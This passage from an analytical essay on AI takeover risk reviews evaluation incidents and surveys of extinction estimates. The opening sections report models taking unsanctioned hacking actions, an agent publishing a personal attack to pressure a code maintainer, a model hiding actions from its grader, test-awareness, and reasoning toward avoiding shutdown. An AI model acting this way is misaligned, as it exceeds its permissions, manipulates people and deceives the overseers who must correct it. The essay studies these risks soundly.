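The zero for GPT-5.5 is less reassuring than the zero for Opus 5.5, because GPT-5.5 mostly held back when it expected the attack to be difficult. The low figures for Anthropic's newer models are also hard to interpret. Those models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that somebody was testing their conduct, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. They may have become better behaved, or better at recognising a test. GPT-6 Astra's 32% has the opposite problem, because the model stated in 89% of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated. The figure may therefore be a poor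 guide to what it would do to real people.

The evidence is also limited because all the scenarios were hacking challenges, in which breaking into things is the point, and because the researchers had to rely on the models' own account of their reasoning. They also lacked details of how the companies had trained the models, so their suggestion that training rewards finishing the task too strongly is only a hypothesis. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) broadly agrees with the diagnosis, naming motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task as two faults in the company's models.

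The second fault is a small version of the one Bostrom described. Mythos 5 pursued an assigned goal past the point where its makers would have wanted it to stop, but it was trying to finish a test and showed no sign of a lasting purpose of its own. The incident is good evidence that a machine can understand a limit and ignore it, but it does little to show that today's models seek power.

Such conduct seems to be rare. After four other incidents in which Claude models got into real systems, Anthropic scanned a large collection of transcripts, had a model review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as severe. In those four cases, the evaluators had falsely told the models they were in a simulation with no internet connection. UK AISI has found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more often on its tests, and thinks the way companies train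 them matters more. In the table, however, the rate rises from each OpenAI model to the next, from 0% to 7% to 32%. Measurement should continue, though three models from one company are too few to establish a trend.

### Whether they could get the means

The objection that a program has no body and depends on people for electricity is weaker than it was in 2000, because so much can now be controlled over the internet. A program can send messages, spend money and hire people. Anthropic (2026) describes a case that occurred outside testing, in which a volunteer rejected a code change from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind.

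In 2002, Yudkowsky tried to show that an AI might be able to escape through persuasion alone. He played an AI locked in a computer and talked by text with two people who were sure they would never let it out, but both did. He did not publish the conversations, so nobody else can tell why. He later played three more games and lost two of them. The attempts at persuasion in July 2026 also failed.

In 2025 Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND examined whether an AI could cause human extinction if it tried. They began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which an AI would conclusively succeed, because people are too numerous, adaptable and spread out. They did not estimate how likely an AI was to try.

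Vermeer wrote in Scientific American that an AI probably could not cause human extinction with nuclear weapons alone. Even if it launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads at the places with the most to burn, they would send up less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. Vermeer thought an AI could plausibly cause extinction through disease if it could also reach the people who hid.

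Climate change was the surprising threat. Warming from carbon dioxide would leave some places habitable, perhaps near the poles, but industry can make far stronger greenhouse gases that last for centuries. Vermeer's team thought a few hundred million tonnes of these would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. A rough check suggests that this amount is too low. Sulphur hexafluoride, the strongest of the well-known greenhouse gases, traps about 0.57 watts per square metre for each part per billion in the air, and one part per billion weighs about 26 million tonnes. So 300 million tonnes would add about 6.6 watts per square metre, slightly less than two doublings of carbon dioxide, and warm the Earth by around 5°C. That would be a catastrophe, but people could still live in the far north. It is also more than 30,000 times the amount of the gas that escapes into the air each year, so people would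 probably notice the factories making it.

Vermeer's team concluded that to cause human extinction, an AI would have to adopt extinction as an objective, control the physical systems that create the threat, both persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing, and keep going after society had collapsed. They thought that somebody might build such an AI, perhaps unintentionally, but that none of their scenarios could happen by accident.

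The first requirement is too strict for the danger Bostrom had in mind. His calculating device would have destroyed humanity by using up the planet, without any intent to kill. The study also considered only methods that people already understand, and left out a takeover in which machines gradually acquire the farmland and power stations that people need. But Bostrom's machine would still need to control physical systems and survive without people. A machine that killed everyone today would soon stop working, because nobody would be left to mine copper, repair power lines and run chip factories. The slow progress of robots, Moravec's biggest disappointment, is therefore one of the best reasons to think that a takeover could not yet end in extinction.

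### Whether people could stop them in time

People can switch a computer off, and AISI contained the July incident within about an hour of discovering it. But nobody had been watching the test as it ran. The agents had been taking unsanctioned actions since 25 July, and the security team noticed only on the 28th, when one agent used a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

A capable machine might also try to avoid being noticed, so that nobody switches it off. Almost any goal gives it a reason to prevent a shutdown, because it can hardly achieve the goal once it is off. Yudkowsky and Bostrom both later emphasized this argument, which requires only that the machine can plan, not that it fears death.

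Researchers usually look for such plans by reading the reasoning that a model writes down as it works. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitor of this kind probably would not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in one of the company's own incidents, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look acceptable. A model may also leave things out of what it writes. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a training episode in which an earlier model worked out how to hide its actions from the program grading it, without recording this in its written notes. Anthropic says nearly all the severe incidents involved early versions of that model, and that the final version is greatly improved though not free of such behaviour.

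Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think people will have plenty of time to adapt to AI. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare it to electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything, but over decades. An invention has to become a useful product, and then firms, hospitals and governments have to reorganise around it. Factory owners got little benefit from electric motors until they rebuilt their factories to suit them, which took about forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because regulators and insurers will insist on caution. They expect that much of people's work will become supervising AI, and they would rather strengthen ordinary defences than rely on making every model trustworthy.

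The events of July 2026 partly support both sides. Ordinary defences worked: a maintainer read the code and refused it, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect people to contain a fault in this way. But AISI thought that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. No institution had to adopt the agent before it could act. It needed an internet connection and a website that anyone can join.

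The speed of adoption therefore matters more for some dangers than for others. An AI agent can attack software as soon as it has the skill, but it cannot run a steelworks until somebody has automated one. Slow adoption protects well against extinction but much less against a catastrophe that spreads through computers. The protection also lasts only while people choose to keep adoption slow, and a company whose rivals let AI run unsupervised will be tempted to do the same.

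### What would change minds

Good behaviour in tests will not by itself reassure people who fear a takeover. UK AISI found no sign in tests that three Anthropic models would sabotage safety research, but warned that a sophisticated model might do so only when it was confident of success. If that is right, a model waiting for such an opportunity would pass the same tests as a harmless one. Taken too far, this argument makes the danger impossible to disprove, because every good result could be a sign of deception.

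Researchers could avoid this problem by showing that models behave just as well in situations they cannot tell apart from real ones. They could also read a model's aims from its internal workings instead of from what it writes, using a method that had already found hidden aims planted to test it. If the rate of unsanctioned actions then kept falling as models became more capable, the second premise would look much weaker.

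Sceptics should change their minds if a model has a goal that nobody gave it, pursues it from one task to the next and hides it. Nothing in the July incident went that far. It would be stronger evidence still if a model, outside a test, copied itself to other computers to avoid being shut down. The speed of change matters most to Narayanan and Kapoor, so they should worry if power companies, banks and armies hand over control to AI within a few years instead of a few decades. The sign most relevant to extinction would be a supply chain, from the mine to the finished chip, that could run for years without people.

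## How later surveys rank the same dangers

Since 2008 researchers have produced four sets of estimates that cover most of the dangers on the early lists. Artificial intelligence is at or near the top of all four, and natural hazards are near the bottom. The estimates differ much more in the size of the risks than in their ranking. The highest figure for an engineered disease is more than 300 times the lowest, although part of that gap comes from different definitions.

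### A questionnaire, a compilation and a book

*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the results of an informal questionnaire about disasters before 2100, filled in by people at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford in July 2008. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction from any cause was 19%. The median was 5% for nanotechnology weapons, 5% for superintelligent AI, 4% for all wars together, 2% for the biggest engineered pandemic, 1% for nuclear war, 0.5% for a nanotechnology accident, 0.05% for the biggest natural pandemic and 0.03% for nuclear terrorism.

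The form had no questions about climate change, asteroids or world tyranny, and several people wrote these in. Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank answers, and warned that some of the blanks might have meant zero. Counting those as zeros could lower the median a great deal. For example, if six people out of ten write 1%, 2%, 4%, 6%, 10% and 20%, and the other four skip the question because they think the danger absurd, the median of the six answers is 5%. With four zeros added, it is 1.5%.

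Pamlin and Armstrong (2015) wrote *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* for the Global Challenges Foundation. They collected the best estimates they could find for each danger, without surveying anyone, and called the results placeholders. Their figures are for an "infinite impact", meaning that everyone dies or that civilisation collapses into great suffering and never recovers. They also estimated the chance of reaching the "infinite threshold", a disaster large enough to start a chain of events that might lead to an infinite impact.

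For nuclear war over the next hundred years, they gave 5% for the threshold and 0.005% for the infinite impact, so one in a thousand wars that reached the threshold would go on to the infinite impact. For a natural pandemic they gave 5% and 0.0001%, or one in 50,000, because a disease leaves power stations and farmland intact. For AI they gave 0 to 10% for both, because they expected a machine that could reach the threshold to go on to the infinite impact. They gave 0.1% for the infinite impact from dangers nobody has thought of, nearly three times the total for all the named dangers they had figures for, excluding AI.

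In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated a 1 in 6 chance of an existential disaster of any kind, including permanent tyranny, within about a hundred years. AI accounted for most of the risk, at 1 in 10, followed by engineered pandemics and unforeseen dangers from human activity, at 1 in 30 each. He gave odds of 1 in 50 to a mixed group that included nanotechnology, tyranny, aliens and radical scientific experiments. Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage were each 1 in 1,000, and natural pandemics were 1 in 10,000.

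Ord warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a forum user called MichaelA thought even this was surprisingly precise for such a subject. MichaelA also could not tell whether the 1 in 10 for AI covered only a machine that seizes power, or also a machine that obeys a tyrant and a future in which people gradually hand over their decisions. If Ord meant only the first, his estimate for AI as a whole should be higher.

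Four years later, in *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord explained how the risks had changed. Climate risk had fallen, partly because emissions were well below the worst path that scientists had considered. The UN's climate panel had also narrowed its likely range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which showed that the risk had been lower all along. Nuclear risk had risen because of the war in Ukraine, a likely arms race and the withdrawal of a foundation that had paid for about 45% of the work to reduce it. Ord had kept his nuclear figure low partly because nobody knew a scientifically supported way for a war with existing arsenals to kill everyone.

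### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a contest in which experts and superforecasters estimated the same risks and tried to change one another's minds. Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accurate short-range predictions. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar's summary of the AI results reverses these numbers, but its tables record answers from 88 superforecasters, so Williams must be right.

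The organisers could not reward correct predictions of extinction, so they scored questions about dates after 2030 by how accurately participants predicted one another's answers, a method called reciprocal scoring. They also gave prizes for persuasive arguments.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 20% and 9%. "Extinction" included any fall in the population to below 5,000.

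The two groups disagreed most about AI. AI experts gave it a 3% chance of causing extinction by 2100, and superforecasters gave it 0.38%. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that four months of argument hardly changed either group's views, and suggested that people had looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought. If so, much of the gap reflects what people believed before the contest began, and another four months would probably not have closed it.

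Surveys of AI researchers cover only one danger. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals or conferences, about 15% of those they contacted. The median answer was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or some equally permanent and severe loss of human power. This figure therefore covers more than extinction, and the main version of the question had no time limit.

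### The estimates side by side

The table shows each danger from Bostrom's 2002 ranking through to the tournament. The 2008 and 2022 columns cover extinction, the 2015 column adds permanent collapse, and Ord's adds every other permanent loss of potential. The last column gives the superforecasters' figure first, then the experts'. A dash means the source gave no separate figure.

| Danger | Bostrom 2002, rank | Guardian 2005, chance and danger out of 10 | Oxford 2008, extinction by 2100 | Pamlin and Armstrong 2015, infinite impact within 100 years | Ord 2020, existential catastrophe by 2120 | Tournament 2022, extinction by 2100 |
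|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 4 | High, 8 | 5% | 0–10% | 10% | 0.38% / 3% |
| Engineered disease | 5 | Terrorism: danger 2 | 2% | 0.01% | 3.3% | 0.01% / 1% |
| Nuclear war | 2 | Low, 8 | 1% | 0.005% | 0.1% | 0.074% / 0.55% |
| Nanotechnology | 1 (weapons), 6 (accident) | — | 5% (weapons), 0.5% (accident) | 0.01% | Part of a group at 2% | — |
| Natural disease | 9 | Very high, 3 | 0.05% | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.0018% / 0.01% |
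| Climate change | 11 (runaway warming) | High, 6 | — | 0.01% (200 years) | 0.1% | — |
| Other natural disasters | 10 (asteroids) | Several labels | — | 0.00013% (asteroids) | 0.01% | 0.0043% (superforecasters) |
| Unforeseen dangers | 7 | — | — | 0.1% | 3.3% | — |
| All causes | At least 25%, existential, no date | — | 19% | — | 17% | 1% / 6% |

The different end dates matter little. At the same annual risk, the experts' 6% over the 78 years to 2100 would rise only to about 7.6% over a full century. The definitions matter more, especially for tyranny, which could account for a substantial part of Ord's total but none of the tournament's.

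Nanotechnology still shared first place in 2008, but the 2022 summaries give it no figure of its own. AI has moved up from fourth place in 2002. The Guardian's ratings are hard to compare with the others because they describe the chance of an event, such as a pandemic, in words and score its danger as a number, so the two can't be multiplied into a single measure of risk.

The tournament produced separate estimates for catastrophe and extinction, and the dangers rank differently on each. The superforecasters thought nuclear war was the most likely cause of a catastrophe by 2100, at 4%, ahead of AI at 2.13%, natural disease at 1% and engineered disease at 0.8%. Yet they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. Dividing the chance of extinction by the chance of catastrophe shows roughly how often they expected a catastrophe to kill everyone.

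| Danger | Oxford 2008: of disasters killing a billion people, the share that kill everyone | Superforecasters 2022: of disasters killing a tenth of humanity, the share that kill everyone |
|---|---|---|
| AI | All of them | 1 in 6 |
| Engineered disease | 1 in 5 | 1 in 80 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 10 | 1 in 54 |
| Natural disease | 1 in 100 | 1 in 560 |

These shares are rough, because the person with the middle answer to one question may be far from the middle on the other. But both groups put AI highest and natural disease lowest, and the gaps are large. *The Extinction Tournament*, a 2023 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests that AI stands out because it could deliberately hunt down survivors. Hadshar reports that some forecasters had doubted this, because millions of people live in remote places and a machine would gain little from the effort of reaching them.

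### Why the separate risks do not add up to the total

If the dangers in the 2008 survey were independent, the chance of surviving everything on the form (counting nuclear war under "all wars") would be

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.98 × 0.995 × 0.9995 × 0.9997 ≈ 0.844

That leaves a total risk of about 16%, compared with the stated 19%. A further 4% risk from dangers not on the form, such as climate change and tyranny, would make up the difference.

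But the difference may need no explanation, because the medians for individual dangers do not have to add up to the median total, even when each respondent's own figures are consistent. For example, one of three people might expect a 9% risk from AI and none from anything else, another 9% from disease alone, and the third 9% from war alone. The median for each danger would be zero, since two of the three gave zero, but the median total would be 9%.

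Adding medians can also overstate the total. Suppose each of the three people gives 10% to two of the dangers and nothing to the third, and each leaves out a different one. Every danger then has a median of 10%, and the medians add up to 30%, but each person's own total is only about 20%.

Ord's estimates all come from one person, and his separate figures combine to about 18%, close to the total of about 17% he gave. Rounding explains the gap. The superforecasters' separate medians, however, come to only about 0.47%, less than half of the 1% they gave for extinction from all causes. Subtracting the first figure from the second would not reveal what they feared besides AI, war, disease and natural disasters. The organisers asked about the total separately, and only the individual answers would show what each person had in mind.

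### Who gave the estimates

Three of the four sets came from people at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom ran and where Sandberg, Armstrong and Ord worked. Bostrom also arranged for the institute to take part in the 2015 report, in which Pamlin and Armstrong thank Sandberg, Ord and Drexler. Agreement among colleagues is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers. A commenter on MichaelA's post raised the same worry about future estimates, which might come out close to Ord's because their makers started from his numbers.

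Agreement on AI may reflect the views of even fewer people. Pamlin and Armstrong wrote that the only available estimates came from a small group, a significant proportion of whom had a passion for AI. People who consider the danger negligible seldom publish estimates of it.

The tournament recruited more widely, but not at random. The institute had advertised to organisations that work on existential risk, and about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members give priority to preventing extinction. Before the tournament ended, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Those who stayed may have taken the subject more seriously than those who left.

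Some of the expert groups were very small. The organisers kept questions about extinction by disease out of the main contest, for fear of giving anyone ideas, and put them in separate surveys without discussion. Williams reports that only seven biorisk experts completed the final survey, so their median of 1% for engineered disease is one person's estimate. More than half of the 14 who started were graduate students.

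Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster more worried about AI than most, noticed no one with substantial machine learning expertise among the people he dealt with. He saw only part of the tournament, but his remark is a reason not to read the 3% as the view of people who build AI systems. Grace and colleagues surveyed people who do build them, and the median answer was higher.

However, the experts who specialised in nuclear weapons gave nuclear war a 0.55% chance of causing extinction by 2100, more than five times Ord's figure for a wider set of outcomes, so they were not merely repeating what they had read. Anyone who attributes the experts' views on AI to their social circle also has to explain why the same circle did not lead them to Ord's number on nuclear war.

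The superforecasters were not neutral either. Participants who were better at guessing other people's forecasts tended to give lower risks. Among the fifth of superforecasters who were best at this, the median for extinction by AI was 0.088%, less than a quarter of the figure for superforecasters as a whole. This skill may not be a good reason to trust the lower numbers. Hadshar points out that superforecasters did better mainly because they were good at predicting one another, and they are a small community whose members have spent a lot of time comparing forecasts.

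### How the question changes the answer

Alongside the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public how likely extinction was. Some answered in percentages and others in odds, such as 1 in 1,000. According to a reader's comment under the institute's announcement, the odds version produced estimates about a million times lower. One reader thought this was because percentages make people think of numbers between 1 and 99, while odds remind them of lotteries. Another instead blamed the examples of very rare events that went with the odds.

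If a figure can change a millionfold with the wording, we can learn almost nothing from it about what the public believes. A member of the institute's staff replied that wording probably had a weaker effect on the experts, most of whom already had an opinion, and on superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but a weaker effect could still be large. If the wording changed the superforecasters' answers only tenfold, the effect would still be larger than their disagreement with the experts over AI.

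Grace and colleagues asked some of the AI researchers they surveyed a narrower question, about extinction or a similar disaster caused by people's *inability to control* advanced AI. The median answer was 10%, compared with 5% for the broader question. Losing control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways combined. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but spelling out how a disaster would happen seems to have made it more believable. The separate headings of the 2008 form may have had the same effect, and Sandberg and Bostrom mention this kind of bias in their report.

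A different problem with the disease forecasts is that they seem inconsistent. The biorisk experts' median forecast was that no biological weapons attack would kill 100,000 people by 2050. The superforecasters were more pessimistic, expecting about 0.19 such attacks on average. Yet the experts thought extinction from an engineered disease was 100 times as likely as the superforecasters did. Williams suggests that people may not have connected their answers to the two questions, or that the experts were considering risks the narrower questions missed, such as an AI releasing a disease. The extinction question also covered 50 more years.

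The superforecasters' estimate of the extinction risk from engineered disease also fell about tenfold over the tournament. The discussions had covered smaller outbreaks, which may have changed some minds. But their estimates of a catastrophe from disease stayed roughly the same, so they had lowered their estimate of the chance that a catastrophe would lead to extinction. Hardly anything is known about that chance, which may be why their estimates of it changed so easily.

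### How the 2022 forecasters have done since

Most of the tournament's questions run for decades, but 38 of the 172 now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

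| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On average, the superforecasters had given these four outcomes a 9.7% chance, and the experts 24.6%. The more sceptical superforecasters did poorly, but this counts against them less than four separate failures would, because all four outcomes depended on how fast AI improved and one mistaken belief could have caused every error.

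By contrast, the forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The experts were further off on both measures. Neither group was consistently too cautious about new technology, and the two were about equally accurate over all the resolved questions.

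Both did much better than members of the public. But individual forecasters could not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The institute notes that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen. A rule that always predicts "no change" will be right about extinction every year until extinction happens, so its success is little evidence about the risk.

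The institute had hoped that accuracy in the short run would show whose long-range estimates to trust, but so far it has not. The most accurate forecasters were about as worried about extinction as the least accurate, and the correlations were all close to zero.

The underestimate of AI progress still matters for the superforecasters' 0.38%, because they partly doubted that very capable AI would arrive at all. Hadshar reports a follow-up survey in which participants estimated the risk on the assumption that by 2070 cheap AI systems could fully replace human labour, or would change the economy just as much. The median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who took part, and from 2% to 6% among the experts. On the same assumption, their medians for extinction by 2200 were 3% and 7%. The higher numbers are therefore a better starting point for someone who now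 expects such systems well before 2070, even if he trusts the superforecasters completely. The rest of the gap between the two groups comes from disagreement about what the machines would do.

Few of the forecasters seem to have made that adjustment. When the institute asked some of them again in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, most kept their estimates, according to *The Extinction Tournament*. Over roughly the same period, forecasters on Metaculus raised their estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe from 6% to 15%.

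A newer panel made a similar mistake about AI. In 2025 the same institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about human-caused epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a leading team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most expected that to happen after 2030, but tests suggested that a model released in April 2025 could already do it. These figures are for a far smaller disaster than extinction, but they are more useful than most of those in the comparison table because they are tied to a specific development that would raise the risk, and somebody could check whether it had happened.

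The next large batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have declared by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the experts 9%.

### Whether such figures are worth using

Pamlin and Armstrong knew their numbers were rough, but published them because they thought the lack of any numbers was one reason so few people took an interest in these risks. They hoped somebody would correct the estimates. Numbers also make disagreements easier to see, since two people can agree that the risk from AI is "small" when one means 3% and the other means one in a million. People who refuse to estimate a risk still have to decide how much to spend on it, so they end up acting on an estimate anyway, usually one nobody has examined.

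However, if humanity is still here in 2100, an estimate of 0.38% will have done only very slightly better than one of 3%. A figure with a decimal point also looks like a measurement. MichaelA worried that people would anchor on Ord's table, and a reader who has seen "1 in 10" may find it hard to consider 1 in 1,000. Karger and colleagues accept that even skilled forecasters have limited ability to predict rare or unprecedented events.

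The tournament gives some idea of where those limits lie. The experts and superforecasters gave fairly similar and sensible answers to questions with a long historical record. Past epidemics suggest a chance of 20% or slightly more that a natural disease will kill over 1% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The experts estimated about 8% and the superforecasters about 4%, and both could cite better medicine as the reason for their lower figures. The groups disagreed most about engineered diseases and AI, where they had no record to start from.

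It is also unclear how much anyone should defer to such a result. *The Extinction Tournament* reviews the tournament's methods and finds no serious fault in the incentives, but lowers an earlier estimate of the chance of extinction by AI only from 33% to between 20% and 25%. It notes that the participants had been similarly reluctant to defer to one another.

The exact level of risk may not matter for some decisions. The organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, and the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share, although their estimates of its risk differed by a factor of eight. They disagreed about how to divide $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on these dangers. By the end of the tournament, the superforecasters gave the most to preventing nuclear war.
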